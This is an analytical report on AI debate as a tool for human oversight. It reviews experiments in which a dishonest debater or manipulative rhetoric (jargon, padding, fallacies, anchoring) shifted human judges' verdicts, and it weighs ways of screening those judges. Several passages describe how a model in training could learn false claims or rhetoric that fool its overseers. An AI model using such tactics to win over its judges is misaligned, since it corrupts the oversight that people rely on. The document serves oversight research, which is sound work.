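Carro and colleagues set out to measure how often debate corrects people and how often it misleads them. They needed enough participants who started out wrong and could be corrected, and enough who started out right and could be misled. So they first asked participants to choose between two general statements, such as that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous". If a condition had too many people from one group, a script removed some of that group's responses at random.

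This balanced people's general beliefs but not their answers to the specific questions, which determined the accuracy scores. In the debate condition, 62% of the 47 grounded participants and 20% of the 45 erroneous participants started with the right specific answer. The consultancy condition was less balanced, with 48 grounded participants, 60% of whom started with the right answer, and 32 erroneous participants, 37.5% of whom did. Accuracy therefore started at 41% in the debate condition and 51% in the consultancy condition.

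Accuracy started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes a gain easier to achieve. If the debate had only confused people, so that they all guessed afterwards, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the reported gain. The final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing on its own, because with 92 people the plausible range is about 47% to 68%.

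Unlucky first guesses could have a similar effect. In the four other conditions, 33% of erroneous participants began with the right specific answer, compared with 20% in this one. Unless this group happened to get harder questions, some of its members probably guessed unluckily at first and would have done better on a second try without reading anything. If the erroneous participants here had also started at 33%, the condition as a whole would have started at about 48%, and the gain would have been 10 points instead of 16. The study had no control group that answered twice with no debate in between, which would have measured this effect directly.

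The debate seems to have done more than confuse people. Only 4 of the 38 people who started out right changed their answers, compared with 19 of the 54 who started out wrong. If people had simply guessed again, both groups would have switched equally often. In the consultancy condition, 18 of 41 right answers and 16 of 39 wrong ones changed, as would happen if people accepted whichever answer the consultant argued for.

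The second fact comes from the group conditions, where participants also read a debate and gave a verdict alone before any discussion, so we can add those verdicts to the comparison. We calculated the counts in the table from the percentages in the paper.

| What participants heard | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
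| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Debate, main condition | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, before talking to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 25 | 58 |

The combined group started close to 50% accuracy, so a return to guessing explains little of its 10-point gain (plausible range about 5 to 16 points). Its final accuracy was clearly above 50%. Debate therefore seems to have helped these judges, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

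It's less certain that debate beat consultancy. The combined group finished 10 points ahead of the people who heard a consultant, but only 80 people were in the consultancy condition, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −2 to 22 points. The size of the lead matches the earlier studies, which makes it more believable.

The questions have weaknesses too. In all ten topics, the true general statement was that scientists had succeeded or were making progress, which gave an advantage to anyone who tends to believe in technological progress. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. One supposedly false statement is that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then gave up on it. But the government paid to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971, so participants who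 chose this statement had some justification. Such errors in the answer key would make judges look worse than they were.

### Recognizing a sound objection

None of these experiments was designed to test empty arguments, but they suggest how an opponent might help. In the earlier heart drug example, a judge who hears only a consultant has to notice alone that nothing connects the blood protein to heart attacks. In a debate, the opponent can point this out, and understanding an objection is usually easier than thinking of it.

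This can fail if the opponent doesn't raise the objection, as happened in nearly half of the mistaken verdicts on debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, or if the judge doesn't recognize that the objection is sound. The defender of the heart drug will reply that the protein is a "validated surrogate endpoint", and the judge then has to work out whether that is true or just another impressive phrase.

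The debate about supersonic flight that Carro and colleagues reproduce illustrates the second problem. The honest side says that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976, and that the US ban on civil supersonic flight had kept it off profitable routes across America. The other side claims that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and adds, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This line is neat and logically valid, but its premise is false. Judges who have heard of Concorde will see this at once, but others see two confident experts contradicting each other and can't tell from the transcript which one is lying.

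An opponent whose job is to win will also object to sound arguments, so the judge has to tell sound objections from spurious ones. This is the original problem of telling sound arguments from hollow ones, now applied to objections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge who hears only a consultant accepts 85% of sound arguments and 65% of hollow ones, a difference of 20 points. In a debate, the judge rejects an argument whenever an objection to it seems convincing. If sound objections convince the judge 80% of the time and spurious ones 40%, the judge accepts 20% of hollow arguments and 60% of sound ones, and the difference doubles to 40 points. But if sound objections convince the judge 60% of the time and spurious ones 55%, the difference is only 5 points, and the judge does better with the consultant alone.

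Debate therefore helps when objections are easier to judge than the arguments they attack. Verified quotations and some background knowledge make objections easier to judge. This may explain why judges did best with hidden stories and worst with unfamiliar technology, although those experiments also differed in their judges, debaters and formats. Carro and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack and less when it has to change their minds.

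### Whether 58% is good enough

Carro and colleagues think their results support using debate to help people supervise more capable systems. Their judges were untrained, read about 600 words on a subject they didn't know, and couldn't check anything. If such people become more accurate after reading a debate between two copies of a much more knowledgeable model, trained judges with better tools should do better still.

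Training can also tolerate some wrong verdicts, as long as honesty earns more reward than dishonesty on average. In a debate where judges have accuracy A, the honest side wins with probability A and the dishonest side with probability 1 − A, so the advantage of being honest is 2A − 1. In a consultancy where half of the assigned answers are wrong, the same formula gives the rate at which judges accept right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones.

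| Experiment | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Advantage of honesty in debate | Advantage of honesty in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters | 84% | 74% | 68 pp | 48 pp |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 76 pp | 56 pp |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% | 40 pp | 20 pp |
| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% | 15 pp | −2.5 pp |

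For COVID-19 claims, debate doubled the reward for honesty. In the last experiment, debate gave a small reward for honesty and consultancy gave none. If the remaining errors were random, a developer could average them out by collecting more verdicts.

The case against relying on such judges is that their errors were not random. Across the three debate groups in Carro's study, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% among grounded participants and from 28% to 44% among erroneous ones. Debate helped the erroneous participants more, but they were still right less than half the time, so an honest debater would usually lose in front of them. Taking a majority vote among them would make this worse. A majority of 55 independent judges is right about 90% of the time if each judge is right 58.6% of the time, but only about 19% of the time if each is right 44% of the time. If most of the judges share a misconception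 about a subject, training a system on their verdicts would teach it to defend that misconception.

Several AI models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85% to 93% of the same questions correctly before seeing any debate, while the human judges were right 58% of the time. A developer who replaced the models' answers with these judges' verdicts would get a much worse training signal. The point of oversight is to avoid having to trust the models, and we could check their answers here only because the questions were easy for experts. But to protect us from an untrustworthy system, human verdicts have to catch its errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers, and judges with this accuracy can't do that reliably.

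These debaters also hadn't been trained to beat human judges. Carro and colleagues note that their results describe average claims, not the worst ones a system could find. A system in training would learn which false claims win, and honesty's advantage on those claims could be smaller than 15 points or even negative. Khan and colleagues found, encouragingly, that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, but they tested this with AI judges and stories with verified quotations.

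For now, a pool builder has good reason to prefer debate to consultancy, but the fact that a verdict followed a debate is little reason to treat it as reliable. Debate is safest to use on questions where the disagreement can end in something the judge can check, such as a quotation, a calculation or a fact in a trusted source. On other questions, 58% may be enough for a training signal that combines many verdicts with other evidence, but it is far too low for deciding whether to release a system.

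## Testing judges with jargon, padding and fallacies

In the debates described so far, missing evidence, a weak opponent or impressive wording could each cause a wrong verdict, and the experiments couldn't show how much the wording contributed. Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested the effect of wording separately. They took AI-written debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches with manipulative rhetoric, but left the other side's unchanged. The rhetoric moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (pp) on average.

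### Four stories and 68 debates

The stories come from *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022), which collected 191 short mysteries from a puzzle website to test AI models. The website's readers usually choose among four or five answers, and 47% of them solve the average puzzle. In one story, somebody steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom during a dinner party. One debater correctly accuses Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose suit has large pockets.

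Each side makes three speeches, first retelling the facts that suit it, then accusing its suspect, then rebutting the other side. Both debaters must keep to the facts of the story, which the judge can't read. For each story, Liu and colleagues generated one plain debate and then 16 altered ones, applying four kinds of rhetoric to each side in two versions each, for 68 debates in all. They rewrote only the accusation and rebuttal of the treated side, the one given the rhetoric.

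The jargon versions describe ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. One example in the AI's instructions is a witness with "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure". Each fallacy version uses one of seven common errors, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible. The anchoring versions present one early interpretation as the starting point and keep returning to it.

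The padded versions, which the researchers call verbosity, add a second reason with its own facts from the story, so they are longer but not empty. Because the extra evidence can reasonably make a judge more confident, a shift toward these speeches doesn't prove that people reward length for its own sake.

The researchers recruited 400 people online. Each person judged one debate after a practice round and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. The researchers excluded 31 people from the analysis, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369.

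### Separating influence from correctness

Suppose that only the wrong side used jargon, and accuracy fell. The jargon might have won people over, or it might have confused them so much that they guessed. Giving jargon to the right side helps to separate these explanations, because persuasion would then raise accuracy and confusion would not. Liu and colleagues therefore treated each side equally often and analyzed which side people chose, whether or not it was right:

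logit P(choose A) = α + βX

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Side A speaks first. X is +1 if side A has the rhetoric, −1 if side B has it, and 0 if neither does. The constant α measures a general preference for side A, and β measures how strongly the rhetoric shifts verdicts toward the side that has it.

With the estimates α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, the formula gives side A a 69.3% chance of winning when the rhetoric supports it and 52.0% when it supports the other side. The average shift toward the treated side is half that gap, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the rhetoric had no effect, about two studies in a thousand would produce a result this strong.

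| Debate | People | Chose side A | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side treated | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side A treated | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Side B treated | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The model poorly fits the plain debates, in which neither side used rhetoric. People chose side A most often in these debates, so adding rhetoric to side A doesn't seem to have helped it. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, and the difference between 66.9% and 49.7% doesn't depend on their judgments.

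By our calculation from the paper's totals, judges were right about 60% of the time when the right side had the rhetoric, 43% when the wrong side had it, and 51% in the plain debates. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, as we would expect if the rhetoric persuaded people without confusing them. But 51% is no better than guessing, so these people judged even the plain debates poorly.

### The four kinds of rhetoric

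| Rhetoric | People | Shift toward treated side | 95% interval | Identified treated side | Also identified the kind of rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 72 | 11.1 pp | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% | 21% |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 pp | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% | 8% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 pp | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% | 8% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 pp | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% | 8% |

All four shifts go in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be chance (p = 0.956). The experiment supports the claim that this mixture of rhetoric moves judges. It doesn't establish that jargon alone does so in a debate, although jargon-like additions have impressed non-experts in other settings, such as the neuroscience experiment. It also doesn't show that padding is worse than jargon, and only the padding treatment added evidence.

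### Who resisted

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating and which side seemed more biased. Of the 297 people who judged treated debates, 30% named the treated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014).

This pattern doesn't show that noticing rhetoric protects people from it, because they were asked about bias after they gave their verdict. Someone who had just rejected a side's case may have called that side biased for that reason alone. People also reported bias in 49% of the debates where the researchers had added none, compared with 55% of those where they had added some, so they could hardly distinguish the two (d′ of about 0.17).

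Even if noticing protects people, it didn't make them more accurate. Those who named the treated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The treated side was right about half of the time, so a judge who marks it down loses about as many right verdicts as they gain. Suspicion of jargon improves accuracy only if the wrong side uses more of it. Otherwise, a judge has to evaluate the evidence.

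Knowing the bias by name made no difference to how often people followed it, and experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't improve accuracy. People who knew detective stories and mystery puzzles well were right 42% of the time, while those who knew them little were right 58% of the time. That difference is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. High confidence didn't indicate accuracy either, as the 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half of the time.

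The most promising difference was in how people explained their verdicts. Liu and colleagues classified 242 written explanations by the main reason given. People who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. The researchers suggest directing judges toward certain kinds of evidence and giving them aids such as checklists.

But nearly all of this advantage came from the necklace story, in which the dents in the carpet were the decisive clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16, many of whom focused on the colonel's pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% against 76%). In the remaining two stories, only three people cited it. A judge told to look for physical evidence would do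 well only where it settles the case. Citing physical evidence didn't protect people from the rhetoric either, since those who did so still chose the treated side 69% of the time.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

The researchers showed every rewritten debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the treated side and none changed away from it; otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and unselected jargon may have a smaller effect. The selection is realistic in that training also keeps whatever wins. However, the plain speeches were not selected this way. A rewritten speech could have passed because it happened to explain a clue more clearly, and the experiment would then attribute that effect to the rhetoric. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed its verdict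 in 4 of the 64 treated debates that were kept and GPT-5.4 in 23, so a different panel of models would have kept different debates.

The untreated side also couldn't answer the rhetoric, because its speeches stayed the same word for word. It couldn't point out, for example, that a "localized temporal inconsistency" only means that a witness got a time wrong. Exposing such tricks is a large part of an opponent's job. The experiment shows that having an opponent doesn't automatically neutralize rhetoric, but an opponent who can respond may reduce its effect.

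Four stories are also a small sample. The analysis treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although people who judged the same story saw mostly the same facts and often the same sentences. This is an old problem in psychology. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) argues that researchers seldom take their choice of materials into account. The danger here is that rhetoric works in some stories and not in others. A story that favors one suspect can't create a false shift, because each side got the rhetoric equally often.

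To estimate how much this might matter, suppose the true shift varies between stories with a standard deviation of 10 pp (an invented figure). An average over four stories then has an extra standard error of 10/√4 = 5 pp, which widens the 95% interval from 2.9–14.2 pp to roughly −3 to 20 pp. The result would still be good evidence about these four stories but weak evidence about others.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people favor the first speaker, but the difference could also come from the stories. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories, and always second in the other two, about a briefcase and a school trophy. Even if order had no effect, the first pair would be the two easiest stories one time in six.

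Some evidence suggests that the order mattered. Of the guilty votes that readers on the puzzle website cast for the two suspects, the culprit got 84% and 53% in the first pair of stories and 58% and 86% in the second, so the first pair doesn't seem easier for people who read the whole story. The debates about the first pair may still have been easier. To find out, the researchers would have had to swap the speakers within each story.

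The briefcase story also has a weak solution. A master thief is posing as one of four train porters, and the official solution clears the second porter mainly because he forgot a passenger's name and got flustered, which a sophisticated criminal supposedly wouldn't do. Only 29% of the people who explained their verdicts chose the right porter, but the others weren't being unreasonable. Del and Fishel acknowledge that some of the mysteries may be ill-defined. The weak solution doesn't undermine the 8.6-point shift, which doesn't depend on who was guilty, but it makes the judges look less capable than they may be.

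### What 8.6 points does to accuracy

The table assumes a judge who is right in 60% of plain debates, a little better than the people in Carro and colleagues' study of science and technology. It applies the average shift to this judge and repeats the earlier measure of how much more often honesty wins than dishonesty.

| Who uses the rhetoric | Judge's accuracy | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|
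| Nobody | 60% | 20 pp |
| Only the wrong side | 51.4% | 3 pp |
| Only the right side | 68.6% | 37 pp |
| One side per debate, each equally often | 60% | 20 pp |

If only the wrong side uses rhetoric, the judge's verdicts become almost useless for training. The 95% interval puts accuracy between 46% and 57%, and at the low end the judge would reward dishonesty more often than honesty. If both sides use rhetoric equally often, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. More generally, accuracy falls by 8.6 points times the difference between the share of debates in which only the wrong side uses rhetoric and the share in which only the right side does.

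The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. A debater on either side wins 8.6 percentage points more often by using rhetoric against an opponent who argues plainly, so training would push both sides toward rhetoric. If both debaters used it, the model predicts that the effects would cancel and accuracy would stay at 60%. But Liu and colleagues did not test such debates, and two speeches full of jargon may be harder to judge than two plain ones.

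The rhetoric helped the right and wrong sides about equally, whereas Khan and colleagues found that persuasiveness helped the honest side more, at least with AI judges. Their debaters could become more persuasive by choosing better quotations. Here both debaters had the same pool of facts and mostly changed how they presented them.

Better judges should lose less accuracy. The shift is 0.366 in log-odds whatever a judge's starting accuracy, so a judge who is right 88% of the time would fall only to about 84%. This assumes that rhetoric sways people just as much when they have verified quotations in front of them, and it might well sway them less.

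### Building a test for one's own judges

Someone with a pool of judges can repeat this experiment on the kind of question those judges will handle. As with the matched pairs of arguments, specialists should agree on the right answers first, and each judge should see only one version of a question. The specialists should confirm that the available evidence supports each answer, a check that would have excluded the briefcase story. Each question needs three versions of the debate: one plain, one with rhetoric on the right side, and one with the same rhetoric on the wrong side. For each debate, half of its judges should see the speakers in the opposite order.

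Older advice calls for dozens or even hundreds of questions, but Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them carefully and report the result for each. He reanalyzed a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret. The average effect was clear, but nearly half of the 20 scenarios did not produce it. His advice to look at every item is sound for any test. His small numbers suit researchers who want to know why an effect occurs, but a pool builder also wants to predict results on new questions. That requires more variety, and ten questions seems a sensible minimum.

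The plain version of a speech should be a rewrite too. When an AI model adds jargon to a speech, it may also correct the grammar or tidy the structure, and judges may respond to those changes instead. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had this problem when measuring which traits of an answer raise its score from a reward model. They had an AI rewrite each answer to change one trait, such as its sentiment, and then rewrite the result to change the trait back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels accidental changes that both share, such as corrected typos, but only if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, not people, but a test of judges could easily use it by translating the jargon version back into plain language and using the result as the plain version, after checking that the facts are the same.

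Padding should add words but no facts, and the effect of extra evidence should be tested separately. The test should include rewrites that nobody has selected for their effect. Anyone assembling a pool of judges who also wants to know the worst case can add a second set of rewrites that have already fooled an AI judge, and report the two results separately. In some of the debates, the opponent should be able to read the rhetoric and answer it. If the rhetoric no longer shifts the judges' verdicts in those debates, the remedy is a better debate format rather than different judges.

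The size of the shift that such a test can detect depends on the number of verdicts. When choices split roughly evenly, the standard error of the shift is about 50/√n percentage points (pp), where n is the number of independent verdicts on treated debates. With 297 verdicts, this gives 2.9 pp, in line with the published interval. Detecting a true shift of 8.6 pp four times out of five takes about 265 verdicts, and detecting the 7.2 pp shift for jargon alone takes about 380. If each judge gives several verdicts, the analysis has to group them by judge as well as by question, and the test will need somewhat more verdicts.

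The test can compare debate formats, training programs or whole groups of judges, because a pool of judges can complete enough debates. It is too imprecise for deciding which applicants to hire. After 40 treated debates, one judge's shift would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a judge immune to jargon would often look the same as one with the average weakness. Reducing the error to 3 points would take nearly 280 debates per judge.

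## Screening judges

A few hundred verdicts can show how well a group of judges resists jargon, but an AI company also needs to screen individual applicants. It can give them a receptivity scale, a reasoning test or a work sample, which is a set of past debates with known answers. After hiring them, it can hide check items with known answers among their ordinary tasks. No study seems to have compared these four methods on judges of AI systems. If judges differ widely in accuracy, a work sample of 20 debates should raise the accuracy of those hired about twice as much as a fairly good reasoning test would, but it takes each applicant several hours.

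### What researchers and companies check now

Debate experiments have mostly screened people for diligence. Liu and colleagues recruited only people with a 100% approval rate on the website Prolific, meaning that researchers had accepted all their earlier work there. Recruits then had two attempts at a question about the task's purpose. Carro and colleagues required a 95% approval rate and dropped people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. Such checks catch people who click through without reading but don't identify good judges. The people who passed Liu's checks were right in only 51% of the plain debates.

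Other AI studies screen for knowledge. The 46 contractors in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded, and earned $35 an hour. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) tested knowledge more directly, requiring people to answer at least seven of ten background questions about a research paper correctly before judging a video about it. Testing such specific knowledge suits oversight, since expertise seems to protect people only when it covers the impressive part of an argument. But with only ten questions, someone who knows 60% of such answers would pass 38% of the time, and someone who knows 80% would fail 12% of the time.

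Many projects select judges by how well they agree with the researchers or with one another. In 2022, OpenAI chose the roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, partly by how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026) trained 25 graduate students on 50 reference items until their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, passed 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, only a separate team could exclude people, either for failing attention checks or for disagreeing too often with other annotators. This kept the researchers from removing people whose verdicts they disliked. The team excluded one person,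 and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result by only 0.1 points.

Agreement among judges is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but selecting for it can remove the best judges. Suppose typical judges are right in 30% of the debates where the wrong side uses jargon, and one careful judge is right in 80% of them. If everyone judges independently, two typical judges agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while the careful judge agrees with a typical one only 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). A company that dropped judges for low agreement on these debates would drop the careful judge first and keep those who share an error that a model can exploit.

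### Receptivity and decisions at work

No published study appears to have tested whether people who are less receptive to empty text make more accurate oversight judges. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues gave their judges a receptivity scale or a reasoning test. The closest evidence comes from Littrell's research on corporate language.

In his third and fourth studies, people took a situational judgment test, which measures decision-making in workplace scenarios. Those who saw more business savvy in the generated statements made worse decisions. QOSHE reports that this receptivity was the only significant negative predictor of test scores, ahead of job satisfaction, clear feedback and trust in one's supervisor. The result held in a second, more educated sample of people working in finance, human resources, marketing and business administration. More receptive people also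 tended to see their supervisors as charismatic and find corporate mission statements inspiring, according to Kara-Yakoubian.

This evidence is better than a correlation between two sets of ratings, because the outcome is a decision that can be good or bad. But handling a problem at work is different from judging which of two arguments is sound. None of the competing predictors QOSHE lists is a test of reasoning, so general reasoning ability might explain both results. In that case, an ordinary reasoning test could work just as well. Littrell calls receptivity a "robust negative predictor" of work decisions, but a robust relationship can still be too weak to be much use in assessing one applicant.

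Littrell himself advises against using the scale to hire people yet. In an interview quoted by The Health Care Blog, he said it is "not quite ready yet to be used as a high-stakes screening instrument". According to The Washington Times (2026), he doesn't intend it to replace established cognitive tests. He first wants to compare scores with sales figures and supervisors' ratings in real companies.

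In a hiring test, the scale seems unlikely to be harder to game than questionnaires in which people describe themselves, though QOSHE mentions this as a possible advantage. Applicants who guess what the scale measures can rate everything low. Meaningful statements could be added to expose this, but applicants could still look up the published items.

How much people liked AI did predict their accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where they checked labels that an AI system had suggested. The half who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the system's mistakes. This task is closer to oversight than Littrell's, though it involved labels instead of arguments. The largest group of participants skipped the survey about AI, so the result describes only those who chose to answer it. Distrust also helps most when the system is often wrong. If the system is nearly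 always right, a suspicious judge may reject more good answers than bad ones. Applicants to an AI company also have an obvious reason to say they like AI.

### What a weak predictor is worth

Even without direct evidence, we can calculate how much a screen would help under different assumptions. Suppose judges' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (pp), and the company hires the fifth of applicants with the best scores. Their average score is 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in accuracy is

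gain = correlation × 1.40 × 8 pp

If the screen has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, the people hired are 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than the average applicant, or 3.4 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.1, the gain is only 1.1 percentage points.

The lower figure may be closer to the truth for reasoning tests. In the research on profundity, reasoning had an average correlation of only about 0.14 with the ability to tell empty statements from meaningful ones. Judging a debate also requires skills that rating sentences does not. Even the higher figure is about a third of the advantage that judges have usually gained from hearing a debate instead of a consultant.

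### Work samples

A work sample needs no theory about which traits make a good judge, because applicants do the job itself. Its main weakness is luck. Suppose applicants are right about 70% of the time on average, and their true accuracy again varies with a standard deviation of 8 pp, which is a variance of 8² = 64. Chance adds a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3/n to a score on n debates. For 20 debates, that is 0.0105, or 105 in squared percentage points. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between applicants:

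64 / (64 + 105) = 0.38

With 100 debates, the variance due to chance drops to 21, and the reliability rises to 64 / (64 + 21) = 0.75.

These figures show how far to trust a good score. An applicant who gets 18 out of 20 right (90%) has scored 20 points above the 70% average, but the best estimate of their true accuracy is only 70 + 0.38 × 20 = 78%. For an applicant who gets 90 out of 100 right, the best estimate is 85%.

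The correlation between score and true accuracy, which is the square root of the test's reliability, is 0.62 for a 20-debate test and 0.87 for a 100-debate test. Hiring the top fifth therefore gains 0.62 × 1.40 × 8 = 6.9 percentage points with 20 debates and 9.7 with 100.

These estimates assume that judges' true accuracy varies by 8 points. If it varies by only 4, screening on 20 debates gains 2.0 pp, hardly more than the 1.7 pp from a reasoning test with a correlation of 0.3, and screening on 100 debates gains 3.7 pp. Each person in the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues judged only one debate, so the results can't show how much judges differ. A company could find out by giving a trial group many debates each and checking whether the people who do well on half of them also do well on the other half.

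Forecasting offers an encouraging precedent. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament funded by US intelligence, each year picked out the 2% of its volunteers who had predicted world events most accurately. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of these people stayed in the top group the following year, and that individuals' results correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next. Putting the best forecasters together in teams may explain some of their continued success. Oversight also differs from forecasting in that a model in training can find arguments that fool even judges with excellent records, while world events do not adapt to the people predicting them.

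Work samples cost more than questionnaires. The sessions in Liu's study paid $4.50 and took about 15 minutes, including the questionnaires. At that rate per debate, a 20-debate test takes five hours and costs $90 per applicant. If the company hires one applicant in five, the test costs $450 per judge hired, and a 100-debate test costs $2,250. For attorneys at $400 an hour, even the 20-debate test would cost $10,000 per judge hired.

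Applicants also have to take the test without help. Several AI models answered at least 85% of the questions in Carro's study correctly before any debate, so someone who secretly consulted a chatbot could beat nearly every honest applicant. All applicants should judge the same debates, because some debates are much harder than others. Among the people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest.

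Asking judges to explain their verdicts can reveal right answers that came from luck. One of Liu's judges saw too little evidence against either train porter and admitted to "just going with my gut". That verdict was wrong, but a guess like this would be right about half the time. Scoring explanations is partly subjective, though. The two researchers who classified the explanations agreed on the main reason in 80% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

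### Hidden checks during the job

People may try harder in a test than they do months later, and some contractors have used AI to do their work. Checks hidden among a judge's regular tasks measure performance under normal conditions. If 5% of tasks are checks, a judge who gives 400 verdicts a month completes 20 checks. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of that month's score is about 10 points, so one bad month is weak evidence about a judge. After five months and 100 checks, the standard error falls below 5 points.

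The same checks quickly reveal changes across a whole pool of judges. Fifty judges complete 1,000 checks a month, which reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points if the checks cover many different questions, so a drop of 5 points would be easy to detect. This matters because a model in training may learn a trick that works on most judges at once and that no hiring test could have covered.

Old checks won't detect such a trick, however, because they contain old arguments. The company should regularly have the current version of the model argue for both right and wrong answers to questions with known answers. Fresh arguments also make the checks harder for judges to recognize. But checks can only cover settled questions, and judges may do worse on unsettled ones, where the company needs them most.

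### Comparing the four screens

The gains in the table assume that true accuracy varies by 8 points and that the company keeps the top fifth.

| Screen | What it measures | Cost | Gain in accuracy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptivity scale | How impressive a person finds empty sentences | A few minutes | 1.1 pp if the correlation is 0.1, 3.4 pp if it is 0.3 | Reasoning about arguments; faked answers |
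| Reasoning test | Whether a person checks a tempting answer | Under an hour | The same as for a receptivity scale | Knowledge of the subject; effort on the job |
| Work sample | Accuracy on similar debates | 5 hours for 20 debates, 25 hours for 100 | 6.9 pp for 20 debates, 9.7 pp for 100 | Later effort; questions without known answers |
| Hidden checks | Accuracy during normal work | About 5% of paid verdicts | The same as for a work sample of equal length, but only after hiring | Questions without known answers; new tricks, if the checks are old |

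A company can save money by giving applicants a cheap test before the debates. Suppose it gives everyone a reasoning test that has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and keeps the top half. It then gives them 20 debates each and hires the best 40%, so it still hires one applicant in five. The reasoning test adds about 1.9 pp of accuracy and the debates another 4.5 pp, for a total of 6.4 pp. Giving the debates to everyone would add 6.9 pp but cost twice as much. If the reasoning test is unrelated to accuracy, the total falls to about 4.8 pp, so the company should check the correlation on its own applicants before relying on the test.

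A work sample can also include debates designed to mislead, such as ones in which only the wrong side uses jargon. Two applicants with the same average score may do very differently on these. If each applicant judged only a handful of them, the company could reject people who fail nearly all of them but couldn't rank the rest.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A company could screen verdicts instead of judges, keeping only those that judges feel sure about. Carro and colleagues found that people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate across all verdicts, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that standard, so a company would have to pay for about 3,600 verdicts to get 1,000 it could use.

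In Liu's study, by contrast, the 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time. They made up 29% of the judges, so the two studies looked at similarly confident groups. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Carro's 75% comes from only about 60 to 90 verdicts, but the true figure is probably above 60%, and the one for Liu's confident judges is probably below that.

One explanation is that Carro's questions were about the real world. A person who remembers Concorde will be confident, and correct, that supersonic airliners existed. Liu's thefts were fictional, so nobody could know about them beforehand, and confidence could only come from the debate. Carro's results show that such confidence can be unreliable, since people who questioned a consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

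The rhetoric in Liu's study may also have created false confidence. Among the four in five judges who read a debate where one side used it, more confident judges were more likely to choose that side. Each extra point of confidence raised the odds of choosing it by 19%, so the odds were about twice as high for a judge who rated their confidence 7 as for one who rated it 3. The result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it doesn't show whether the rhetoric made people confident or confident people were easier to sway.

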